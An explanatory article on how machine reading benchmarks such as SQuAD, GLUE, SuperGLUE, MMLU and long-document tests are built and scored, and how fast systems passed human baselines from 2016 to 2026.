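# Progress on language understanding and reading benchmarks, and how to judge when a breakthrough might come

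## How machine reading is tested and scored

A reading benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare how well computer systems handle written language and to track progress from year to year. Computers have been tested on children's reading exercises since at least 1999, but the early collections held a few hundred or a few thousand questions, too few to train the systems researchers wanted to build. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) removed that limit with more than 100,000 questions on paragraphs from Wikipedia. The many tests published since then differ considerably in what they require, so a score means little to someone who doesn't know what the test requires or how the answers were scored.

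### The systems that take the tests

Nearly all the systems now being tested are language models, programs that take some text and assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is not. To write, the model picks a probable token, adds it to the text and predicts again. It learns to predict in pretraining, when developers have it guess each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and after every error adjust the numbers inside it to make the right token more probable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of a particular task, such as questions with their answers. Developers may then reward the model for correct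 solutions to problems whose results can be checked, especially in mathematics. A model that has learned in this way to write out intermediate steps before it answers is called a reasoning model.

Any text a model consults while answering must fit in its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) reports that windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to as many as a million, but warns that a model does not track every part of a long text equally well.

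The way systems are tested has also changed. In the early years, developers fine-tuned a model on thousands of items from a benchmark and then tested it on items they had held back. SQuAD was divided for this purpose, with 80% of its articles for training, 10% for development and 10% for the final test. Google's BERT, the best-known model of that period, learned in pretraining to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers turn such models into classifiers by fine-tuning them on labelled examples. Now developers more often give a model the item in a prompt, sometimes after a few solved examples, and don't update its weights for the test. The two kinds of score are not quite comparable, because fine-tuning trains a model on items from the same benchmark, which a prompted model hasn't seen unless they were in its pretraining text.

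### Four kinds of test

The oldest kind of test on the list asks a question about a short passage. In an invented example, the passage reads, "The harbour board built the Skerry light in 1871. Its lamp burned whale oil until 1904, when a gas burner took its place." The question is what fuel the lamp used in its first year, and the system can copy the answer, "whale oil", from the passage. To find it, the system has to connect "fuel" with "oil" and work out that 1871 falls before 1904. SQuAD consists of such items, and Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 192 of them by hand according to what they required. In 64.1%, the answer sentence had a different grammatical structure from the question, 13.6% required the reader to combine several sentences, and 9.1% required some knowledge of the world. The items therefore mostly tested whether a system could match a question to one differently worded sentence.

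Every question in the original SQuAD had an answer in its passage, so systems never had to recognize when an answer was missing. To test this, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable from the passage but aren't. "Who designed the Skerry light?" would be one, and the correct response is to give no answer.

In a second family of tests, the system makes judgements about sentences. One common form is entailment, where the system decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Only two of the nine councillors stayed for the vote" entails that most of the councillors missed it. In another form, the system decides whom a pronoun refers to. In "Ana lent Ruth an umbrella because she had left hers at home", the grammar allows "she" to be either woman. Readers choose Ruth because they know that people lend umbrellas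 to those who lack one, which the sentence does not state.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled eight tasks in *SuperGLUE*, including these two forms. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, so they excluded any that required specialist knowledge, such as medicine. The tasks can still involve everyday knowledge, which can help or mislead a system. For example, one item pairs a report that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died with the statement that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did have one, so a system that answers from memory gets the item wrong. The correct label is "false", meaning that the statement does not follow from the report, which does not mention the accident.

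Researchers have often used SuperGLUE and its predecessor GLUE to measure general language understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) points out that this treats success on a few particular tasks as progress on understanding as a whole.

Broad multiple-choice exams test stored knowledge as well as reading. Consider an invented question: "Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver (B) pancreas (C) spleen (D) kidney". It comes without a passage, so a system can parse it perfectly and still fail if it has not stored the fact. The standard exam of this type is MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from law to computer science. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the United States medical licensing exam. The paper presents the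 exam as a measure of more than narrow linguistic understanding, although the exam's name refers only to "language understanding". *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which analysed the answers of 4,272 models on an archived public leaderboard, reports that accuracy drops considerably in subjects such as abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. These subjects also require calculation, which is a more likely reason for the drop than poor reading.

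The last kind of question is about a book-length text. Suppose a character in a new novel, Mira, hides a letter in chapter 3, and her reason emerges only in chapter 27. The system receives the whole book and the claim "Mira hides the letter because she thinks her brother forged it." In a separate run, it receives the book and a false version of the claim, "Mira hides the letter because she thinks her husband forged it." It has to label each claim true or false. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of this form based on 67 novels averaging about 127,000 tokens. Readers checked 121 of the pairs to see how much of the book each one needed. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of these pairs, while 47.9% required reasoning over the entire book.

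Nearly all of those novels were deliberately chosen from 2023 and 2024. A model may have been trained on summaries and discussions of a famous novel, and can then answer without using the text it is given. New fiction removes most of that help. The test also requires a large context window. A model with a window of 128,000 tokens could attempt only 617 of the 1,001 pairs, because the other books did not fit.

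### From answers to scores

Accuracy is the number of items a system gets right divided by the number of items. It suits any test with a fixed list of possible answers, but interpreting it requires knowing what guessing would score. Guessing scores 50% on a two-way judgement with equally common answers and 25% on a four-option exam. An accuracy of 60% is therefore a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score on the first test and almost half of the way on the second.

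Karpinska and colleagues use pair accuracy, a stricter measure than accuracy on single claims. A system earns credit only if it labels both a true claim and the matching false claim correctly. Random guessing gets both right 25% of the time, but a system can score lower than that. For example, a model that calls every claim true would score 50% on single claims and 0% on pairs.

Free-form short answers need something else, because a correct answer can take several forms. SQuAD reports two figures. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, once the scoring program has stripped out punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlap in words. It combines precision, the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the words in the reference that also occur in the answer:

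$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the question is who reported visions at Lourdes. The reference answer is "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" and the system answers "Bernadette Soubirous in 1858". Two words match. The answer has four words and the reference three, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.50 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67 \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.67}{0.50 + 0.67} \approx 0.57$$

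Exact match is 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for F1, twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two strings, which here is 4/7, or 0.57 again. If a question has several reference answers, the system gets the highest of the resulting scores. If a second annotator had written just "Bernadette Soubirous", F1 would rise to 4/6, or 0.67. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

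The system in this example named the right person but lost almost half the credit. A worse problem is that F1 can give a wrong answer high credit. If the reference is "not guilty", the answer "guilty" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so it earns an F1 of 0.67, more than the correct answer about Bernadette earned at first. F1 also ignores word order, so "man bit dog" scores a full 1.0 against "dog bit man". *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering benchmark, reports that its human testers lost points for writing "0" where the reference had "zero". These scoring errors matter less when two systems answer the same items and are affected about equally often. They matter more to anyone who wants to know what share of the answers was right, because F1 does not measure this. An F1 of 80% can come from eighty perfect answers and twenty worthless ones, or from a hundred answers that are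 each slightly off.

Benchmarks made up of several tasks also combine the task scores into one. SuperGLUE averages its eight task scores with equal weight, for lack of a fair way to weight them differently. Its pronoun task has 146 test items and its largest task, on news articles, has about 10,000, so one pronoun item affects the overall score roughly as much as 70 news questions.

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on the same items under stated conditions. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each test question from paid online workers, who were advised to spend two minutes on every five questions. They treated the second answer as the human attempt and scored it against the others. Humans scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, and most mismatches came from extra or missing words ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the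 monsoon trough") rather than real disagreement. For the novels, Karpinska and colleagues hired new annotators for six books, one per book, who had already read the book they were given. They agreed with the original labels on 148 of 152 claims, or 97.4%. That figure is for single claims, whereas the models were scored on pairs.

### Three senses of "breakthrough"

Somebody who asks when machine reading will see a breakthrough may have any of three events in mind.

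One kind of breakthrough is when the best system passes a human baseline, meaning it scores higher on a benchmark than a stated group of people did. This has a definite date, but it depends as much on who those people were and the conditions they were tested under as on the machine.

Another kind of breakthrough is a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Its size in years is the gain in score divided by the previous yearly gain. If the best score had been rising by 2 points a year and one new system lifts it from 30 to 50, that is ten years of progress. A discontinuity can happen far below the human baseline, which might be 90 on the same test.

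The third is reliable reading of long, new texts. Such a system would nearly always answer questions correctly about a novel or case file written after its training, even when the evidence is hundreds of pages apart. It would also identify questions that can't be answered from the text. A single benchmark can provide evidence of this ability but is unlikely to prove it.

One set of scores can satisfy the first sense but neither of the others. For example, the best system on a short-passage test with a human baseline of 87 might score 58, 66, 74, 82 and 90 in five successive years. It would pass the human baseline in the fifth year by gaining 8 points, the same as in every earlier year, so the gain would represent exactly one year of progress and there would be no discontinuity. Because every item comes with a short paragraph that contains the answer, the score of 90 also would not show how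 well the system would handle a whole book or a question that has no answer.

In January 2018, three teams passed the human score on SQuAD, and news reports announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact rejected the claim in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018). It pointed out that the exact answer was always in the paragraph, so a system could in effect cut and paste it, and that the human score was meant to check the quality of the questions. Later that year, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang showed how much scores depended on the form of the questions. A strong system with an F1 of 86% on the old SQuAD scored only 66% on a version that included unanswerable questions. This system was not one of those that set the January records, but its results show that a system could score close to humans and still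 be poor at judging whether a paragraph contained an answer.

Reliable reading could also arrive gradually. If each new model scores a few points higher than the last on questions about whole books, scores may eventually match those of careful readers without any single release looking like a jump.

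## The record on short texts, 2016 to 2026

On SQuAD, SQuAD 2.0, GLUE and SuperGLUE, the best system passed the human baseline between nine and twenty months after the test came out. On other tests, systems stayed below the human baseline for longer. On DROP, a leading model was still below the human score after almost six years. News reports disagree about several of the dates and baselines, so papers and official leaderboards are better sources.

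### SQuAD, with and without unanswerable questions

When SQuAD came out in June 2016, the best model Rajpurkar and colleagues built for it was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that weighed features such as the words a question shared with a sentence. It scored 40.4% exact match and 51.0% F1. Other teams soon did much better with neural networks. Stanford runs each submitted system on a hidden test set and posts the scores on a leaderboard. The best exact match score rose from 60.5% in August 2016 to 71.6% that November, 75.0% in March 2017 and 81.0% in November 2017.

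The human score on this leaderboard is 82.304 exact match. In January 2018, a Microsoft system scored 82.650 on the 3rd, an Alibaba system scored 82.440 on the 5th, and a system from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK scored 82.482 on the 22nd. The test has 9,533 questions, so Microsoft's system beat the human score by about 33 questions and Alibaba's by about 13.

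Press accounts of who came first are unreliable. By the leaderboard's dates, Microsoft was two days ahead of Alibaba. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, from Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, dates the company's score to 11 January and presents it as the first time a machine beat humans. Lee (2018), in *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test*, also says Alibaba was first, and misprints Microsoft's score as 82.605.

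None of the three systems had passed the human F1 score of 91.2, and Microsoft's had scored 88.5. Another Microsoft system fell 0.02 points short on 9 September 2018 and passed the human score on 26 September with 91.7, nine days before Google entered BERT, which scored 93.2. The date when a system first passed the human score therefore differs by almost nine months depending on whether one uses exact match or F1. It also depends on which human baseline one uses. The original paper reported an exact match score of 77.0 for people on an earlier version of the data, and a system on the leaderboard had already scored 77.8 in July 2017.

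SQuAD 2.0 added unanswerable questions in June 2018. One asks for the name of a treaty that the paragraph describes only as "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales". The paragraph also contains "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which a system may copy by mistake. The systems that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tested estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when it exceeded a threshold. The best of them scored 66.3 F1, compared with 89.5 for people. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because almost half of the test questions have no answer.

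The human baseline was also more demanding than the old one, because Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang replaced the single human answer with a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers, which removes many individual slips. Systems still passed it sooner. BERT scored 83.1 F1 in November 2018. On 20 March 2019 the Harbin and iFLYTEK laboratory passed both human scores with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models that combine their answers. Its F1 was 89.474 and the human F1 was 89.452, a difference of about two questions out of 8,862. A single model passed both scores in July 2019. The highest F1 on the leaderboard, 93.2, dates from June 2021, and no entry in the next two years beat it.

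### Exam passages and paragraphs that need arithmetic

Two other passage tests from these years were harder for systems to master. RACE, from April 2017, consists of nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Teachers wrote the questions to test whether pupils understood a text, and Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang note that such questions emphasize interpretation and summary more than SQuAD's do. The paper that introduced RACE reported that the best system answered about 44% correctly and paid online workers 73.3%. It also gave a ceiling of 94.5%, the share of questions that were clear and had a correct answer.

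By July 2019 Facebook's RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, scored 83.2%, well above the online workers. *DeBERTa*, the paper on a later Microsoft model, reports that the model scored 86.8% after training on half as much data as RoBERTa. Nvidia reported 90.9% in 2020. If the workers are the baseline, machines passed it in about two years, but the 2020 record was still below the ceiling.

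DROP, from March 2019, requires calculation as well as reading. If a match report mentions field goals of 23, 41 and 38 yards, a question may ask how much longer the longest was than the shortest. The system has to find the three numbers, pick the right two and subtract. The answer, 18, is not in the text. The first strong system scored 47.0 F1, and experts scored 96.4. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 92.2 for its reasoning model R1, four points below the experts. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because it may reflect errors in the reference answers as well as errors in reading.

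### GLUE and a sentence about councilmen

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, April 2018) combined nine tasks on sentences and sentence pairs into one average, to reward systems that handle language in general rather than one task or one kind of text. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), which also measured how well people do, reports that the best average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019.

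Nangia and Bowman gave online workers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items per task. The workers averaged 87.1. Nangia and Bowman call this a conservative estimate of human performance, since developers had fine-tuned BERT on as many as 393,000 examples of a single task. The workers' limited practice mattered most when they judged whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Their answers matched the official labels 80.4% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the leading system, and Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing brief instructions that fit the labels. On the items where all five workers agreed, which are presumably the clearer ones, people averaged 93.7 across the nine tasks and BERT averaged 83.5.

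The task with the widest gap between people and machines came from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a collection of pronoun puzzles that Levesque and colleagues published in 2012. Microsoft gives this example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. A system that always picks the first noun, or the nearer one, therefore gets one version right and the other wrong. To get both right, a reader needs to know why a council might refuse a permit and who is likely to be planning violence. The puzzle writers also tried to exclude items that could be solved by noting which words often occur together. For these reasons, researchers expected the puzzles to require common sense.

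For a year they seemed to be right. GLUE's version turns each puzzle into an entailment question. A system that always gave the more common answer would score 65.1%, which is also what BERT scored, while people scored 95.9%. Many teams submitted the common answer for every item. Part of the difficulty came from how GLUE divided the data. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues point out that sentences from the 634 training items often reappeared in the development set with a different statement and the opposite label, so a system that memorized the training items could do far worse than chance.

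Microsoft then reframed the problem by comparing the pronoun with each candidate noun and choosing the one closest in meaning in that context, which raised the score on this task to 89.0%. On 6 June 2019 the company's overall GLUE average reached 87.6, half a point above the human 87.1. Most of that last step came from the pronoun task, where a gain of 23.9 points added about 2.7 points to the nine-task average. The task has 147 test items, so the gain amounts to roughly 35 more correct answers. Without them, Microsoft would have averaged about 84.9 and would not have passed the human score on that date.

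The reported size of Microsoft's lead depends on the source. Synced (2019), a technology news site, gives the human baseline as 85.1, which would make the lead 2.5 points instead of 0.5. An average score can also pass the human baseline long before the scores on all the individual tasks do. In early July 2019 the record average was 88.4, but machines exceeded the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. Microsoft later announced that another of its models had reached human level on two entailment tasks, which it said were the last two remaining.

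WinoGrande, released in July 2019, was meant to make the Winograd puzzles a serious test again. It has about 44,000 items, and its developers used an algorithm to remove those that could be solved by word association. At release, the best system scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. Google's ST-MoE, fine-tuned on WinoGrande's training items, reached 96.1% in early 2022. Pronoun puzzles no longer separate machines from people, though not everyone is persuaded that scores above 90% show common sense.

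### SuperGLUE

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues had begun work on a replacement for GLUE before Microsoft passed the GLUE baseline. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, collected about 30 proposals for others, and dropped those that BERT found too easy or that untrained people found too hard. This selection guaranteed a wide gap between BERT and people at the start. In May 2019, BERT with extra training on related data scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. On the pronoun task, BERT got 64.3%, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer, and people got 100%. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) explains that the human figures come from majority votes among several annotators, so they measure the combined answers of a small group rather than the performance of a typical reader.

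The gap on SuperGLUE lasted 20 months, from May 2019 to January 2021. The benchmark was already public in May 2019, and the SuperGLUE paper lists the best outside results as of that month. On the leaderboard of 6 January 2021, a single DeBERTa model scored 89.9 and an ensemble of them scored 90.3. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reports that a Google system, T5 + Meena, had also passed the human baseline by then. The same article places SuperGLUE's release in late 2019, which would shorten the gap to little more than a year.

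After that, scores barely rose. The best was 90.4 in June 2021, according to Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14?* (2020), a question on a forecasting website. Vega v2, the system described in *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), reached 91.3 in October 2022. By then the record had gained one point in 21 months, after gaining almost 19 in the previous 20. Codesota's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists no submissions from leading models since 2022. The page is a weak source, but it is consistent with the SQuAD leaderboard, where the top entries are from 2021. Developers of large models released from 2023 on generally reported results on other tests.

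### From reading tests to exams

The tests they reported were mostly exams. On MMLU, the 57-subject exam from September 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the exam's developers estimated expert performance at about 89.8%. They combined high scores by real candidates on some of the source exams with guesses for the other subjects, and no group of experts sat the exam itself. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra that December, using a method that generated 32 worked solutions to each question. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 92.3% in September 2024.

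These figures show little about reading. The developers also gave MMLU questions to online workers without specialist training, who got 34.5%, about ten points above guessing. Such workers set the human baselines on GLUE and much of SuperGLUE, so poor reading can't explain their low score. Reading matters in the longer questions, such as those with a paragraph describing a patient or a legal dispute, but the total score does not measure it separately.

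MMLU-Pro, released in June 2024, has about 12,000 questions, many of which require several steps of reasoning. Each question has up to ten options instead of four, so guessing scores about 10%. GPT-4o scored 72.6% when the benchmark was released. In late 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured about 90% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, has 2,500 specialist questions, about two-fifths of them in mathematics. Its developers admitted a question only if the leading models of the time had failed it. The best models at first scored about 9%. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% without search or other tools. Stronger models have come out since, so the current record is probably higher. A question may depend on a detail of an ancient inscription or a bird's anatomy, and most people who fail it will have understood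 everything in it except the technical terms. Neither exam has a human baseline comparable to SQuAD's, because no single group of people has the expertise to answer all the questions.

### Reading in other languages

All the scores so far are for English. Belebele, which Meta published in August 2023, tests reading in 122 language variants. It has 900 four-option questions on short passages, and translators produced the same passages and questions in every variant. A lower score in Yoruba than in English therefore can't come from a harder text, although an awkward translation may contribute.

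Early results varied widely between languages. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 88% in English but averaged about 51% across all languages. Since guessing earns 25%, it was more than four-fifths of the way from guessing to a perfect score in English, but only about a third of the way on average. Smaller models pretrained on a more even mixture of about a hundred languages averaged around 56%, despite lower English scores. The amount of text available in a language clearly mattered.

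More recent comparisons mostly use translated exams, which test knowledge as well as reading. OpenAI had professional translators put MMLU into 14 languages, and reported in December 2024 that o1 scored about 92% in English and 75% in Yoruba. MMLU-ProX, a 2025 translation of MMLU-Pro into 29 languages, found gaps of up to 24.3 points between languages with much written material and those with little. In February 2026, Google reported 92.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the multilingual MMLU. Because this is an average, one language 14 points behind the other thirteen would lower it by only one point, so anyone interested in a particular language needs its separate score.

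### How long each test lasted

The table gives exact match or F1 for SQuAD, F1 for DROP, the average task score for GLUE and SuperGLUE, and accuracy for the rest. Months are counted from a benchmark's release to the first score above the human baseline.

| Test | Release | First strong score | Human baseline | Baseline passed | Months | Later high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | June 2016 | 40.4 | 82.3 | January 2018 | 19 | 90.6 (July 2021) |
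| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | June 2016 | 51.0 | 91.2 | September 2018 | 27 | 95.7 (July 2021) |
| RACE | April 2017 | 44 | 73.3 (online workers) | by July 2019 | at most 27 | 90.9 (2020) |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 14 | about 91 (2022) |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | June 2018 | 66.3 | 89.5 | March 2019 | 9 | 93.2 (June 2021) |
| DROP | March 2019 | 47.0 | 96.4 (experts) | not by January 2025 | over 70 | 92.2 (January 2025) |
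| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 | 91.3 (October 2022) |
| WinoGrande | July 2019 | 79.1 | 94.0 | early 2022 | about 31 | 96.1 (early 2022) |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9 | 89.8 (estimate) | December 2023 | 39 | 92.3 (September 2024) |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 72.6 | none | – | – | about 90 (late 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | about 9 | none | – | – | 44.4 (February 2026) |

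The time systems took to pass the human baseline fell from 19 months on SQuAD 1.1 to 14 on GLUE and 9 on SQuAD 2.0, then rose to 20 on SuperGLUE, about 31 on WinoGrande and 39 on MMLU. A forecaster in spring 2019 who expected systems to pass the baseline on each new test faster than on the one before would have been wrong about SuperGLUE, WinoGrande and MMLU, and badly wrong about DROP.

Wider starting gaps do not explain the longer intervals. Systems closed the gap on SQuAD 2.0 at about 2.6 points a month (23.2 points in 9 months), on SuperGLUE at 0.9 (18.3 in 20) and on MMLU at 1.2 (45.9 in 39). These rates are only a rough guide, since a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on another. The early baselines also came from online workers, while those for MMLU and DROP refer to experts, so the later tests set a higher standard. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose by about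 35 points in the first 13 months, or 2.7 a month, about as fast as on SQuAD 2.0. This is evidence of rapid recent progress, but the exam mainly tests specialist knowledge and reasoning.

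## The record on long documents

Most passages in the tests described so far take up a page or less. In a long document, the relevant sentences make up a tiny share of the text and may be hundreds of pages apart. The largest context windows can hold all of *War and Peace*, but a model may still fail to use all of the text correctly. By late 2026, the best models answered almost nine in ten questions correctly on one test that required them to combine evidence from about 100,000 tokens of plain text. They did much worse when an answer depended on a long series of changes, or when they had to read tables from images of pages.

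### Four demands on a reader

Suppose a system receives a museum's 400-page file of letters, inventories, loan forms and minutes about one painting. The easiest questions are about a single stated fact, such as the value an insurer put on the painting in 1931. The system only has to find the letter that gives the figure and copy it. Researchers often test this ability by placing a sentence in a long, unrelated text, a test they call a needle in a haystack.

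Other questions require facts from several places. To identify the two inventories between which the museum's stock of Dutch pictures grew most, the system has to find the count in every inventory, subtract and compare. If it misses one, it can still produce a plausible answer.

State tracking, which means following something that changes through the text, is usually harder. Suppose staff moved the painting sixty times and the question is where it ended up. If each entry names the new room, the last entry is enough. But if the last entry records only that the painting swapped places with the founder's portrait, the answer depends on where the portrait was hanging, which may depend on an earlier swap, and so on back through the file.

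The most demanding questions require a judgement about the whole text, such as whether "the board never doubted that the painting was genuine". One sceptical letter would refute this claim, but to confirm it the system has to read everything and recognize doubts that the writers expressed indirectly. Many of the claims about novels that Karpinska and colleagues collected are of this kind.

### What the tests found from 2023 to 2025

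*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the position of a fact affects a model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that passage around. GPT-3.5 answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the passage came first, 53.8% when it was tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it answered 56.1% correctly, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage.

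In 2024, Nvidia's RULER test added harder tasks, such as finding several needles, tracing a value from one variable to another and picking out the most frequent words. GPT-4's average score fell from 96.6% on texts of 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000. All the models tested had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half did well at that length.

The gap was wider on the novels. GPT-4o did best, judging 55.8% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would get 25%. None of the models with downloadable weights did better than guessing, although some had done well on needle tests. Across models, accuracy was about 60% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle and about 42% on those that required the entire book. We can infer little about current models from these 2024 results, but they show that a high needle score is poor evidence that a model can judge a whole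 book.

Tests with longer texts also tend to have harder questions, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of length. In 2025 the database company Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, keeping the task fixed and varying only the amount of text around it. Accuracy fell as the text grew, even when the models only had to copy a list of repeated words with one odd word in it. When they had to find a sentence that answered a question, accuracy fell faster if that sentence was less similar in meaning to the question, or if the text contained sentences that resembled it but did not answer the question. Chroma also placed the answer in 11 different positions and found little difference between them, so the lower accuracy that Liu and colleagues had found for answers in the middle of a text did not appear on this task.

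Two tests that OpenAI released in April 2025 are harder than an ordinary needle test. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as requests for poems about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce the reply to the third one. In GraphWalks, the text is a long list of links between items named with meaningless codes, and the model has to list the items a given number of steps from a starting point. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 scored 61.7% on GraphWalks lists of up to 128,000 tokens and 19% on longer ones.

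Scores on a later version of MRCR rose quickly. On the test with eight similar requests spread over a million tokens, Anthropic reported 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. These scores are the average similarity between the model's reply and the correct one, not the percentage of replies that were correct.

Human baselines on long texts depend heavily on how much time readers get. LongBench v2, from December 2024, has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to two million words. Human experts with search tools scored 53.7%, but they had only 15 minutes per question, too little to read most of the texts in full. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%, passing this human baseline in the month the test came out.

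### Scores on plain text in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025) released a test of 100 questions, each with a set of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens. The documents are plain-text versions of material such as company reports, legal papers and government consultations. No document states the answer directly, so a model has to combine evidence from several of them, for instance to compare a financial measure across companies. Students wrote the questions and made them hard enough that three weaker models failed them.

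OpenAI's o3 led at first with 69%, already above the 40% to 60% that individual human testers typically got on their first attempt. The testers' low scores suggest that a person working through that much dense material often misses something. They don't mean that the questions were unfair, because at least one tester answered each question correctly and testers mostly agreed with the official answers once they saw them.

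Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the highest score on the current version, 88.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*. Step 5 Preview follows with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. The record has risen by about 20 points since August 2025, although some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The top three scores are within 2.4 points of each other, which is too close to rank the models reliably on a test of 100 questions.

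Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the company's methods, now lists the test among its legacy evaluations. The company's main index still includes a test on long documents, GDP.pdf, with 100 tasks that each require an answer based on a PDF. Graders check each answer against a list of requirements, and it passes only if it meets all of them.

Models do much worse on medical files. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* reports results on a test built by Wisedocs, a company that processes medical records for insurers. Models have to piece together a case from long, fragmented records. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both have 41.7%. The best result on a separate completeness score is 64.8%, so omissions seem to be a large part of the problem. The best scores on the two tests differ by 45 points, but the tests use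 different scoring as well as different documents, so the gap can't be attributed to the difficulty of medical reading alone.

### StateBench and the difficulty of following changes

Tests on real documents make it hard to tell whether a model missed a fact, misread it or combined it wrongly with other facts. StateBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2026, isolates state tracking by using artificial lists of instructions. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) describes how it was built. Each list gives starting values to 2 to 16 variables and then changes them. The lists contain 8 to 64,000 instructions, and the model is always asked for the variables' final values.

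The test has four tiers, which differ in what an instruction can do. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal first generate a list of instructions for the hardest tier, where variables swap values and occasionally receive new ones. They then replace the swaps with simpler instructions to make the other three versions. All four versions have the same number of variables and make changes at the same positions, so a lower score on a harder tier must come mainly from the kind of change. The table shows a small invented list in each version. In it, x starts at 3 and y at 8. Sums wrap around at 100, so 103 becomes 3.

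| Tier | What an instruction does | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values ("r-trivial") | repeats the variable's first value | x = 3, y = 8, x = 3, x = 3, y = 8 | x = 3, y = 8 |
| New values ("aperiodic") | replaces the value with a stated one | x = 8, y = 3, x = 5, x = 3, y = 5 | x = 3, y = 5 |
| Adding ("soluble") | may add to the variable's current value | x = x + 5, y = y + 95, x = 5, x = x + 98, y = y + 2 | x = 3, y = 5 |
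| Copying ("general finite") | may copy another variable's value | swap x and y, x = 5, swap x and y | x = 3, y = 5 |

In the first tier, a model only has to find any one line that sets x, and in the second, it only has to find the last such line. In the adding tier, it has to include every change to x since x last received a stated value. In the copying tier, it has to trace a value back through all the variables that held it. Missing one line can therefore make the answer wrong in the two harder tiers, while most missed lines in the easier tiers don't affect it.

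Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal measured this difference as the share of steps at which altering a value could change the final result. The median share is 0.08 in the two easier tiers and about 0.75 in the two harder ones. Many short Python functions from an existing test of code understanding also scored very high on this measure, so following such changes matters for reading programs. The researchers do not settle how often ordinary prose requires it. A story usually says where a character has gone, as in the new-values tier, but accounts, card games and chains of ownership can resemble the harder tiers.

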